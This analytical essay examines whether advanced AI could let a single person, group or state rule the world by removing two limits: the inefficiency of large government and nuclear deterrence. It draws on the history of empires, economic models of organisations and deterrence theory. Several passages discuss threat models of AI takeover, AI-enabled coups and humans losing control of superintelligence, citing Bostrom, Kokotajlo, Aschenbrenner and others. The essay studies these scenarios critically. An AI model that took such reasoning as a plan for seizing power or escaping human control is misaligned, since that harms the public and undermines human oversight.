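# Could advanced AI let a single actor overcome the limits of state bureaucracy and nuclear deterrence?

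## The argument and what it claims

No person, group or state has ever ruled the whole world. One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) gives two reasons for this. The first is that large governments work badly. Instructions change as they pass down through many levels of officials, reports change on their way up, and a distant province can cost more to hold than it yields. The second is that nuclear weapons, which nine states now have, make their owners too dangerous to conquer. If AI removed both obstacles, a single actor might be able to rule the world. That actor could be one person, a small group acting as one, or a state, and the argument is not equally strong for each.

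In steps, the argument is this:

1. The costs of running large organisations limited how far states could expand.
2. Nuclear weapons limit conquest today.
3. AI agents could remove the organisational limit, by doing the work of officials, managers and soldiers.
4. AI could remove the nuclear limit, by letting an attacker destroy, block or get round a rival's retaliation.
5. A single actor could therefore gain power that nobody has held before.

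Premises 1 and 2 concern the past and the present, so historians and strategists can test them. Premises 3 and 4 are forecasts of what could happen. Someone may accept all four premises and still think the outcome in step 5 is unlikely.

### Agents, deterrence and decisive advantage

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. While a chatbot can explain how to book a flight, the agent in Shivam's example from *AI in 2026* searches for flights, compares them, fills in the passenger's details and books once the passenger approves.

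As of late November 2026, AI agents do best on tasks where a machine can check the result. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to press reporting relayed by Faisal in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). They are weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that in October agents finished 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided, up from 13% in March, according to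 TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such workplace figures as proof that the benchmark charts mislead.

Much of a ministry's work is work that no program can score, so the weaker results matter more for premise 3 than the working week does. Both forecasts concern much stronger systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most tasks that people do, and superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A large enough number of obedient agents with roughly human ability might be enough for premise 3, but most defenders of premise 4 have superintelligence in mind. AI could therefore remove the organisational limit years before the nuclear one, or without ever removing the nuclear one.

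Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the forces needed to retaliate would survive the attack. Strategists call nuclear retaliation after absorbing an attack a second strike, and they call it secure if no attack could prevent it. Submarines at sea and mobile launchers on land help secure a second strike because an attacker must find them to destroy them. A disarming first strike is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before they can be used.

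A state can deter a much stronger one. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad* gives the example of North Korea. The United States is far stronger in conventional arms and might even "win" a nuclear exchange, but it does not impose its will on North Korea because of the damage it would suffer. This sets a high bar for premise 4, since an attacker who destroys most of an arsenal may still lose several cities to the remaining weapons.

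A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to impose one's will on all rivals and keep that position. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The closest historical candidate is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, but whether it qualifies is disputed. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of the book led by Katja Grace, one participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities during those years. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found domination by the United States plausible, but thought that any small group involved would have struggled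 to dominate the world that way.

The United States did not try. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, gives reasons that apply to human organisations generally: they dislike staking everything on an even chance, they fear splits in their own ranks, and a first strike would have been enormously expensive and done enormous moral and political damage. Bostrom argues that an AI system might lack these inhibitions. If he is right about humans, poor organisation limits both the size of a state and its readiness to use a lead it already has, which links premise 3 to premise 4.

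### Who holds which part

No known text contains all five steps. Writers with different questions in mind have supplied the parts.

Econlib's *State formation* (2011), a blog post prompted by a book by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, explains premise 1 by the cost of collecting taxes. Where transport is expensive and much of the output is food that spoils, collecting taxes beyond a certain distance costs more than the ruler receives. Premise 3 comes from Wei Dai, who suggested in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that copies of one AGI, all loyal to one person, would not have the conflicting aims that make large organisations costly. He was writing mainly about companies.

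These two pieces fit together less well than the numbered list suggests because they describe different limits. Transport and spoilage limit the empire's growth in the Econlib post, while staff with their own interests limit the firm's growth in Wei Dai's. AI agents would remove the old limit on empires only if disloyal or ill-informed officials held back their growth more than bad roads did.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest statement of premise 4. In *The free world must prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls the military advantage from superintelligence "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance, and that a lead of months might do so if AI progress became very fast. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider such dominance possible, but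 expect rivals to sabotage an AI project that seemed likely to achieve it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a few people, or one, could seize a state using AI far more advanced than today's.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the dominance doctrine and compares it with two others. The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise all opponents easily; the paper cites Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and his co-authors, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence, so that no human actor gains the power in step 5. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without producing weapons that let one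 actor prevail over everyone else. They reject premise 4, but many could accept premise 3, and some fear an extreme concentration of power inside societies.

The comparison shows that the argument depends on conditions the five steps leave unstated. The actor must keep control of its own AI and be well ahead of its rivals, since two states with equally good agents would both govern better and neither would gain on the other. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, the result depends on how fast AI progress becomes, how long the fast phase lasts, and how far the leading project can manage without outsiders. Finally, bureaucracy and nuclear weapons must be the limits that matter. If empires also stopped growing because their neighbours formed alliances or conquered peoples kept rebelling, better administration and a way to defeat nuclear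 deterrence would not remove those obstacles.

### Dominance below and above the nuclear threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that an AI-designed weapon might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and subject every rival to one state's will. The technologies they imagine for this include sensors that detect submerged submarines, systems that locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike.

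Only a strategic monopoly depends on premise 4. A state could reach subnuclear dominance and gain enormous influence but still have to leave its nuclear-armed rivals alone. Whether a weapon stays below the nuclear threshold depends partly on the target's judgment as well as on the technology. A government whose power grid has just collapsed under a cyberattack might consider nuclear retaliation justified.

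### Three actors and three goals

Much confusion about the argument comes from switching between three kinds of actor without saying so. A person or group inside a state, such as a president, a general or the head of a government AI programme, already has some control over public institutions. A private group outside the state, such as a company or an armed movement, must act without them. A state acting as a unit starts with an army, a treasury and often a nuclear arsenal.

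The actors' goals also differ. An actor may want to rule its own state without depending on anyone's cooperation, to dominate states that lack nuclear weapons, or to subdue states that have them. The table gives one example for each combination of actor and goal, with the premises that example most depends on.

| Actor | Ruling its own state alone | Dominating states without nuclear weapons | Subduing nuclear-armed states |
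|---|---|---|---|
| Person or group inside a state | A president replaces soldiers with robots that obey only him. Premise 3 decides the matter. | The same president sends the robots across a border, and no conscript can refuse to go. Premise 3 again, with ordinary military superiority. | A coup leader uses the captured state's AI to disarm a rival. Premises 3 and 4 must both hold. |
| Private group outside the state | An AI company tries to displace the government of its home country. Premise 3 supplies the staff it lacks; the government can hardly use nuclear weapons on its own cities. | Cortés and a few hundred Spaniards bring down the Aztec empire with local allies. For a modern group, premise 3 would have to supply the allies and the administrators. | A group with no territory breaks into a nuclear command network. Premise 4 decides, and retaliation has no obvious target. |
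| State | A ruling party governs through automated police and surveillance. Premise 3 matters, premise 4 does not. | The United States and its allies defeat Iraq in 1991. Victory needs neither forecast; governing the country afterwards would bring in premises 1 and 3. | The United States tries to disarm North Korea. Premise 4 decides almost everything. |

The 1991 Gulf War shows that a strong state can defeat a weaker one even if few of the argument's premises hold. Aschenbrenner uses the war to illustrate the value of a 20-to-30-year technological lead. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. But the coalition left Saddam Hussein's government in place, and the argument's organisational premises are about ruling a country rather than defeating its army.

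Nuclear weapons can even help someone who wants to rule alone. A person who takes over a nuclear-armed state also gains its arsenal, which gives foreign governments a strong reason not to intervene. Premise 2 is therefore no obstacle to that goal, and the usurper does not need premise 4 to be true.

The numbered steps omit one obstacle to private groups, the government they live under. A government has more force than any company and can monitor it or take it over, so Forethought's note on world government rates a private company as less likely than a government-led project to end up ruling the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued similarly in Grace's discussion that an economically dominant firm would more probably have its assets confiscated than seize everyone else's. He added that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would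 still be smaller than the world's militaries. He made an exception for a sudden and unexpected jump in capability, which might leave a government too little time to react.

A private group's most plausible way to global power is therefore to capture a state or merge with its leadership. An official with such ambitions would most plausibly also work through a state, and starts closer to the goal. Davidson and colleagues think that very rapid AI development might give one country extreme dominance, and that whoever had staged a coup there could then effectively control the rest of the world. On this path, premise 3 has to hold at home before premise 4 matters abroad, and the person has to complete both steps before rival states respond.

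## Whether inefficient government limited the size of empires

Anyone who conquers the world also has to govern it. According to premise 1, the difficulty of governing limited the size of states. Four problems could have had this effect: messages travelled slowly, governors pursued their own interests, the capital lacked local knowledge, and larger states held more people who disliked their policies. If these problems set the limit, empires should have grown, or at least lasted longer, whenever government improved.

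### How large empires became and how long they lasted

In *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978), Rein Taagepera measured the territories shown in historical atlases and listed the three largest states at intervals from 3000 BC. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997), he traced the rise and decline of large states since AD 600. The table gives the seven largest empires in his 1997 data, except that the date of Britain's decline comes from the 1978 list.

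| Empire | Peak area (million km²) | Peak date | Share of land outside Antarctica | First listed date below half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 35.5 | 1920 | 27% | 1950 |
| Mongol | 24 | 1309 | 18% | 1310 |
| Russian | 22.8 | 1895 | 17% | None (17.1 in 1991) |
| Qing (China) | 14.7 | 1790 | 11% | 1920 |
| Spanish | 13.7 | 1780 | 10% | 1830 |
| French | 11.5 | 1920 | 9% | 1960 |
| Islamic Caliphate | 11.1 | 720 | 8% | 847 |

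These area estimates are rough. Taagepera expects errors of about 10%, and his two papers sometimes differ by more. For the French empire around 1950, one gives 14 million square kilometres and the other about 11 million. Measuring by area also makes empires that held steppe, desert or tundra look larger than measuring by population would. Around the year 800, Tang China had about 50 million people, while the Caliphate, which covered far more land, had about 34 million.

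Taagepera measures an empire's duration as the time it spent above half of its stable maximum size. For the 78 large states that have run their course, the median is 130 years, with no trend over five thousand years. Paper, printing and the telegraph made governing easier but did not make empires last longer. If inefficient government did limit the size of empires, rulers may have used these improvements to take more land, so that every empire still grew to the largest size it could hold. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they are equally consistent with something other than administration having ended most empires.

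### Slow messages and disloyal governors

The best evidence that inefficient government limited the size of empires is that the largest states suddenly became much larger around 600 BC. Until then, no state had held more than 1.3 million square kilometres, apart from a brief Assyrian peak of 1.4 million. If a state of 1.3 million square kilometres were circular, with its capital at the centre, its border would be about 650 kilometres from the capital. A rider without relays covered at most 100 kilometres a day, so Taagepera concluded that central control faded once a message took more than a week. By 500 BC Persia held 5.5 million square kilometres, which on the same assumptions would put its border about 1,300 kilometres from the capital. Since then, the world's largest state has always held at least 2.3 million square kilometres.

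Relay stations sped up Persian messages, but Taagepera doubts that speed explains the whole increase. He thinks the Persians also learned to give governors power that the king could take back. Earlier kings had relied on personal ties, and governors without close supervision tended to become independent princes. China later split the authority over each province among three officials who watched one another, and some rulers moved their governors frequently. These were early answers to what economists call the principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when people who give orders cannot fully see or control how others carry them out.

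These solutions often failed. In 847 the caliphs nominally ruled 9.5 million square kilometres but controlled only 4.6 million. By 900 they controlled 1.0 million of a nominal 6.2 million, and in 945 they lost all political power. The Samanids, who took much of the eastern part of the caliphate, had begun as deputies for another dynasty of governors.

However, light cavalry may also explain the jump in empire size around 600 BC. Taagepera himself writes that it had a crucial effect on the size of Middle Eastern states at about that time, and that it reached China four centuries later, when the state of Qin used it to conquer its rivals. A faster army and a better bureaucracy would both allow larger empires, so territorial size alone can't show which caused the jump.

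Administration explains the size of later empires even less well. In the late 1100s the world's largest state, the Jurchen state in northern China, held 2.3 million square kilometres, less than half of what Persia had held seventeen centuries earlier. The Mongols then conquered ten times as much, with technology and organisation that Taagepera considers no different in kind from the Persians'. If such methods were enough for 24 million square kilometres, even briefly, then something other than administration stopped the Jurchen at 2.3 million.

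### How a hierarchy loses its leader's intention

Honest officials also lose information as they pass it on. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) describe an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Eighteen people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last one drew a recognisable cat.

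In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson based a model of the firm on control loss, the share of a leader's intention that disappears as orders and reports pass through the levels of a hierarchy. Let α be the share of a superior's intention that a subordinate carries out, and let n be the number of levels, including the leader and the workers. An order takes n − 1 steps to reach the bottom, so α^(n−1) of the original intention arrives. With seven levels and α = 0.9, that is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the control loss is 47%.

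To see why a best size exists, suppose that each superior directs s people. The bottom level then has s^(n−1) workers. Only part of their work serves the leader's purpose, so useful output is (αs)^(n−1). Let P be the price of a unit of output, r the cost of its materials, w a worker's wage, and β the factor by which pay rises from one level to the next. The total wage bill comes to almost exactly w·s^n/(s − β), which gives

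Profit = (P − r)(αs)^(n−1) − w·s^n/(s − β).

Each extra level multiplies the wage bill by s but multiplies output only by αs. Since α is less than 1, wages grow faster than output, and beyond some point another level costs more than it brings in. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of levels:

n* = 1 + (1/ln α) · ln[ w/(P − r) · s/(s − β) · ln s/ln(αs) ].

In a hypothetical firm, every superior directs ten people and earns 1.5 times as much as each of them. A worker who followed the leader's intention perfectly would produce output worth twice his wage, after the cost of materials. With α = 0.9, profit is highest with five levels, when the firm has ten thousand workers and earns about 1,360 times a worker's wage. A sixth level multiplies the number of workers by ten but cuts the profit to about 450 wages. With seven levels the firm loses money, because each worker produces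 useful output worth 1.06 wages but costs 1.18 wages, including his share of the supervisors' pay.

The result is very sensitive to α. If α rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the same firm's optimal size becomes seven levels and a million workers. Nobody has measured α for the Roman or the Ottoman administration, so one can choose a value that fits almost any size of empire. The model shows that size has a limit if intentions are partly lost at every step, but not what that limit was for any particular empire.

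Other economists have disputed even that. Marris and Mueller argued that monitoring could keep errors from compounding, and Calvo and Wellisz argued that the limit disappears if employees cannot tell when a superior is watching. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments and go further than Williamson, because they think every organisation eventually loses control of itself, whatever its size. In an earlier version of their model, control only fluctuated. They found this unrealistic, so they changed an assumption to make poor requests for information produce disproportionately poor answers. Control then collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight of ten simulated runs of 100 decisions, though they say that the model proves nothing.

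Sending fewer orders was an easier remedy for empires than finding better messengers. The leader in Williamson's model wants to direct all the work at the bottom, but a king could ask a province for taxes and soldiers and leave the rest to the governor. Much less of what he wanted could then be lost as his orders were passed down. However, a governor who decides more can also rebel more easily.

### Knowledge that never reaches the capital

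Even an order that officials pass on accurately can be wrong if the rulers who gave it lacked local knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is about particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper, for example, knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out such details, and the ship may have left by the time a report reaches the planners. Prices let people act on what they know without telling a planner, which is why Hayek thought markets would outperform central planning.

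The economist Kenneth Boulding, whom van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn quote, said that leaders of large, authoritarian organisations risk "operating in purely imaginary worlds". One reason, according to Williamson, is that a leader who already works at full capacity can learn about a new division only by learning less about the old ones.

Hayek argued that a central government lacks the local knowledge to direct an economy well. This may also limit how much territory a ruler can govern, depending on what he wants from it. Most empires did not plan their subjects' harvests or trade, and collecting taxes requires far less knowledge than planning. The need for local knowledge is therefore probably the weakest of the four explanations for why empires stopped expanding. It matters more for a modern ruler who wants to run the economy of every territory he conquers.

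### The cost of holding unlike populations together

The fourth disadvantage of size is that everyone in a state has to live under the same laws and policies, and in a larger state more people want different ones. This would be true even if every message arrived and every official obeyed. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) weighs this disadvantage against an advantage of large states, which is that a legal system, a currency or an army costs less per person when more taxpayers share it. An Independent Institute review of their later book, *The Size of Nations*, calls the disadvantage the "one size fits all" problem.

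In the simplest version of the model, people live evenly spread along a line, and a person's place on it stands for both home and political preferences. A state of size S has its government in the middle. Running the government costs a fixed amount k, so each person pays k/S. Each person also suffers a loss of h for every unit of distance from the government. The average distance is S/4, so the average cost per person is

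k/S + hS/4.

Doubling the state's size halves the first term and doubles the second. The total is lowest at S = 2√(k/h). The best size therefore doubles if the fixed cost of government rises fourfold, and halves if people mind distance four times as much.

Rulers who can ignore most of their subjects choose states larger than the efficient size. Suppose that a ruler needs only a fraction δ of the population, those nearest to him, to accept his rule, and taxes everyone as heavily as the most distant person in that group will bear. In a state of size S, that person lives at a distance of δS/2, and the most profitable size is √(2k/(hδ)). A ruler who needs half of the population chooses the efficient size, while one who needs an eighth chooses a state twice as large. As δ approaches zero, disagreement stops limiting the state's size, although how far δ can fall depends on whether soldiers and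 officials can refuse orders.

This fits some history. In *The Economics of Political Borders*, Spolaore (2012) notes that the autocratic Ottoman government tolerated widely differing minorities, while democratisation in the last two centuries often went with smaller states and attempts to make their populations more alike. Studies he cites link the timing of Yugoslavia's break-up to the linguistic, cultural and genetic distances between its peoples. They also find that civil wars were longer and more devastating among African ethnic groups that colonial borders had divided. He says the empirical study of these costs was still at an early stage, because preferences are hard to measure and change with the borders themselves.

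Calling the difficulty of ruling an unwilling province "inefficient government" stretches the term. The province's people may want independence most when the capital governs effectively and enforces laws they reject. Nationalism, for example, can end an empire whose telegraph lines and civil service work well.

### Rivals, terrain and heirs

Many empires stopped expanding where they met another army. The Mamluks of Egypt turned back the Mongols in 1260. Rome and Parthia, two of the three largest states in the world around AD 100, blocked each other's expansion for generations. Disease could protect a territory as well as an army could. Malaria and yellow fever kept Europeans out of most of tropical Africa until the nineteenth century.

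Geography also influenced which regions produced large states. Peter Turchin, a historian who works with large datasets, catalogued 64 states before 1800 that covered at least a million square kilometres. According to Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), he found over 90% of them in or next to the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. Other regions had good administrators too, so administrative skill alone probably doesn't explain this pattern. *The Economic Approach to Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2022) summarises a later paper in which Turchin and colleagues argued that war with steppe nomads drove farming societies to build stronger governments and defences. On that account, administration was partly a result of military pressure, and empires became large where the pressure was greatest.

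Spolaore also describes a simulation by Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues that addresses why China became one state while Europe stayed divided. They split the land into cells, let neighbouring states fight over them, and made productive cells more tempting to attack. Either the terrain or the distribution of good farmland was enough to produce a united China and a fragmented Europe, without differences in the quality of government. The simulation shows only that geography could have had this effect, but that possibility makes a state's small size weaker evidence that it was badly run.

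Succession is a harder case for both sides. The Mongol empire shrank from 24 million square kilometres in 1309 to 11 million in 1310, when it split among branches of the ruling family that had already been largely autonomous for decades. The Golden Horde held 6.0 million, the Il-Khanate in Iran 3.75 million and the Chagatai Khanate in Central Asia 3.5 million. An empire that cannot pass undivided to an heir is in one sense badly governed, but faster messengers and honest clerks would not have settled which Mongol prince should rule.

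### Small forces against large empires

If the ability to run a large organisation is what limits conquest, a few hundred men far from home should not be able to take an empire. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses three cases in which they did so or came close: Hernán Cortés in Mexico from 1519, Francisco Pizarro in Peru in the 1530s, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. The Inca empire in Peru was the second largest in the world around 1500, and it reached 2.0 million square kilometres without horses.

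Kokotajlo argues that the Spaniards' technology helped them but was far from overwhelming. Their early guns took about two minutes to reload, many soldiers exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and the expeditions were nearly destroyed several times. He describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which the newcomer wins a battle, gains allies, uses them in the next battle, and persuades people that he will be the one in charge. One participant in the discussion under the talk estimates that 98% of Cortés's army was native. Several peoples had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the Tlaxcalans, who joined Cortés, later received better treatment than others. Apart from diplomacy, smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed many defenders.

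Kokotajlo is not a historian, and three famous successes are a biased sample. When asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little, and died of starvation or other causes. The three cases show that small forces can sometimes take large states, but not how often such attempts succeed.

They also show how a conqueror can do without a bureaucracy of his own. According to participants in the same discussion, the Spaniards at first did not speak the local languages. They governed through the native rulers already in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Their control was loose, and direct rule took a very long time to develop, but within a generation they were sending large amounts of wealth to Spain. Inefficient government limited what the Spaniards could do with Mexico but did not stop them from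 taking it. By 1640 Spain held 7.1 million square kilometres, up from 0.8 million in 1512.

### The telegraph and the end of the colonial empires

In the nineteenth century the telegraph cut the time to send a message across the world from months to hours, and railways carried troops inland in days. The British empire grew from 14 million square kilometres in 1837 to 35.5 million in 1920, but it had already reached 23 million by 1850, before any telegraph cable crossed an ocean. It broke up after 1920, even though it then had radio and aircraft as well as the telegraph. The French empire also broke up, shrinking from 10.6 million square kilometres in 1955 to 0.7 million in 1962.

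The British figures exaggerate the collapse. Canada and Australia made up half of the peak area, and Taagepera counts both as independent from 1945, when they joined the United Nations. Their governments had run their own affairs for decades by then, so London had little control left to lose. Britain lost much more control when India and most of the African colonies became independent, and slow communications cannot explain those losses.

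In his 1978 paper, Taagepera argued that Europeans had conquered so quickly more because they were far ahead in technology than because they organised better. As the technology spread, he wrote, the conquered peoples could resist them on more equal terms, and the empires broke up. He made an exception for the Russian empire, which then still existed as the Soviet Union, but in 1991 it too lost about a quarter of its area.

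In Alesina and Spolaore's political explanation, rulers who needed wider consent at home and in the colonies had to give more weight to people far from the centre. Freer trade also made small states viable, because a country that can sell to the whole world does not need a large home market. Membership of the United Nations rose from 51 in 1946 to 193 in 2012. The two explanations are compatible, and neither depends on London and Paris having become worse at administration. Independence movements could also use the railways, newspapers and telegraph lines that the colonial governments had built.

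### How much of the premise survives

A modest version of premise 1 is well supported. Distance and disloyal officials made provinces hard to hold, and before about 600 BC these problems probably kept every state below about 1.4 million square kilometres. They also broke up some later empires, such as the Caliphate. The stronger version, that inefficient government is why nobody has ruled the world, goes well beyond the evidence.

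It is hard to find a fixed ceiling on the size of empires. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk suggested that premodern empires reached about 60 million people, give or take a factor of nearly two, and that those which grew larger by conquest quickly split. The Mongols fit this pattern, but Qing China grew far larger without telegraphs or railways. In 1800, the territory of present-day China held about 37% of humanity, or more than 300 million people.

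The strong version also predicts that as government improved, a few states should have come to hold a growing share of humanity. Taagepera measured this with an effective number of states, which is the square of the world's population divided by the sum of the squares of each state's population. Four states with 45, 29, 21 and 5 people count as three, since the smallest adds little. The effective number was about 5 in AD 100, about 5 again after 1800, and 15 in 1995. More recently, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) did find, in *How Top States Have Become Larger*, that the most populous state's share of the world's population has risen slowly over five thousand years. At that rate, there would be a single world state around the year 5300, or around 4400 if measured by area. They stress that projections are not predictions.

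The pace was probably slow because methods of government spread. Persia's messenger relays, China's civil service examinations and Europe's telegraphs helped the states that invented them, and then helped their neighbours to resist. A state that governed far better than all others for a long time would not face neighbours with equally good methods. European colonial expansion is the nearest precedent, but the lead lasted only until the conquered peoples caught up.

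## Whether nuclear weapons are what stops conquest today

A state far ahead in government and weapons would still face an obstacle that no empire met before 1945, because some of its possible victims have nuclear weapons. Premise 2, that these weapons limit conquest today, combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that nuclear weapons make their owners too dangerous to conquer, and the second is that they are the main reason conquest has become rare. The difficulty with the second claim is that most states have no nuclear weapons, yet they have rarely been conquered either.

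### Destroying cities without defeating armies

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of military force. Brute force, he wrote, takes or holds something against resistance, so its success depends on the enemy's strength. The power to hurt influences the enemy's choices by threatening pain that he can avoid by complying. Unlike opposing armies, two sides' abilities to hurt each other cannot cancel out, because one side's suffering does not reduce the other's. Schelling wrote that nobody believed the Soviet Union could take Hawaii, New York or Chicago, but nobody doubted that it could destroy people and buildings there.

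For most of history, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could do large-scale harm to the enemy's population. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon reads Schelling as arguing that nuclear weapons were revolutionary less because of the size of the explosion than because a state can deliver them on an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. A nuclear-armed government can therefore destroy the victor's capital even after its own army has lost every battle.

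Bombers flew over armies to reach cities before nuclear weapons existed, but conventional bombs did damage slowly. Churchill worried that people might panic during the first raids on London in 1940, but Schelling notes that a few casualties were not going to coerce his decisions. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis emphasizes the speed of nuclear destruction, its scale, and the fact that neither side would escape it. Governments in a conventional war can negotiate once the damage becomes intolerable, but in a nuclear war they could not count on having time to do so.

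Jervis also defines what it means to say that nobody can win such a war. A country might win in the sense of ending the war better off than it began, or in the weaker sense of doing better by fighting than by making the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain and France did not profit from the Second World War, but they did better than they would have under a Nazi victory. Nobody would win an all-out nuclear war even in the weaker sense. A would-be conqueror has even less reason to accept one, since he can avoid it by not attacking.

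### Bidding in nuclear risk

Fearon compares wars between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or in the extreme by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side willing to bid more gets its way. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so how much each side cares matters at least as much as how strong it is.

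A simple calculation shows why this favours the defender. Suppose that a state values the thing in dispute at V and that nuclear war would cost it C. If it stands firm, war breaks out with probability p, and otherwise the opponent gives way. Standing firm is better than conceding as long as (1 − p)V is greater than pC, so the highest risk worth running is

p* = V/(V + C).

Suppose V is 50 and C is 100 for a regime fighting for its survival. It will accept a risk of up to 33%. A stronger state that would like to remove the regime but can live with it might have a V of 5 and the same C, so it should give up at about 5%. The formula does not include conventional military strength. To accept more risk than the regime, the stronger state would have to reduce the nuclear damage it expects from 100 to below 10, and premise 4 would have to provide that reduction.

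The formula also implies that a ruler who wanted the prize as much as the regime wanted to survive would accept as much risk as the regime, even without new technology. Deterrence therefore depends partly on would-be conquerors not wanting conquest too much. That has usually been true of governments since 1945, but it may not be true of every person who might one day control an arsenal.

Fearon again uses North Korea as his example of a weak state that can bid high. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. In the past, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another major power protected it. Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear arsenal now makes it quite secure against invasion, even without an ally.

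North Korea is an ambiguous example of nuclear weapons preventing conquest, because it survived for more than fifty years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. China was its ally, and, as Fearon mentions in a note, Seoul is close enough to the border to be dangerously exposed to conventional missiles. North Korea's nuclear weapons probably made invasion much less likely, but nobody can identify an invasion they prevented.

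Strategists also disagree about how large an arsenal must be. *Waltzing to Armageddon?* in The National Interest reviews Kenneth Waltz's view that even weak and poor states could easily build small forces that would survive an attack and deter the strongest powers. Waltz thought bombs could be delivered by truck or small boat. Fearon is more cautious and argues that North Korea's security depends on whether its forces could reasonably be expected to survive a first strike. This difference matters a great deal for premise 4. On Waltz's view, an attacker who found nine-tenths of an arsenal would have achieved little, while on the more cautious view, a small arsenal might already be vulnerable.

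### Wars that nuclear weapons did not prevent

A nuclear threat is most believable when the survival of the state making it is at stake, and becomes less believable as the stakes fall. Defending an ally is the hardest case in which governments have tried to rely on such a threat. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, surrounded by much larger Warsaw Pact forces, and Khrushchev began to threaten its status in late 1958. The Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* recounts that the United States would have had to attack those forces to relieve the city. Planners could not say what the president would do if the Warsaw Pact destroyed an American division on the autobahn. Schelling thought it unwise to threaten full-scale nuclear war at an early stage. The Soviet Union never took West Berlin, so the threat may have worked,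 but few people would have relied on it to protect their own capital city.

Jervis lists other allies of nuclear powers that were attacked. Vietnam conquered Cambodia, an ally of China, and China then attacked Vietnam despite its alliance with the Soviet Union. Nuclear powers have also fought each other on a small scale, as the Soviet Union and China did on their border. States without nuclear weapons have attacked states that had them. In 1973 Syria nearly pushed Israel off the Golan Heights, and Israel had no reason to be confident that the Syrian army would stop there. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain.

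Some strategists think nuclear weapons make such wars more likely. If both sides know that neither will start a nuclear war over a border province or a distant client state, they can fight there more safely. Glenn Snyder called this the stability-instability paradox, and Jervis reports that some observers explained Soviet interventions in Africa the same way.

Recent attacks have gone further. In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid short-range drones in cargo trucks near air bases deep inside Russia and launched them using the Russian mobile phone network. By Ukrainian estimates, the drones destroyed at least ten bombers and hit 41 aircraft in total, some of them used for nuclear command. Russia had long declared that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. It responded with 400 drones and 40 missiles aimed at Kyiv, and did not repeat its nuclear threats.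 Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, opens her Foreign Affairs essay *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) with this operation and concludes that nuclear deterrence is not working.

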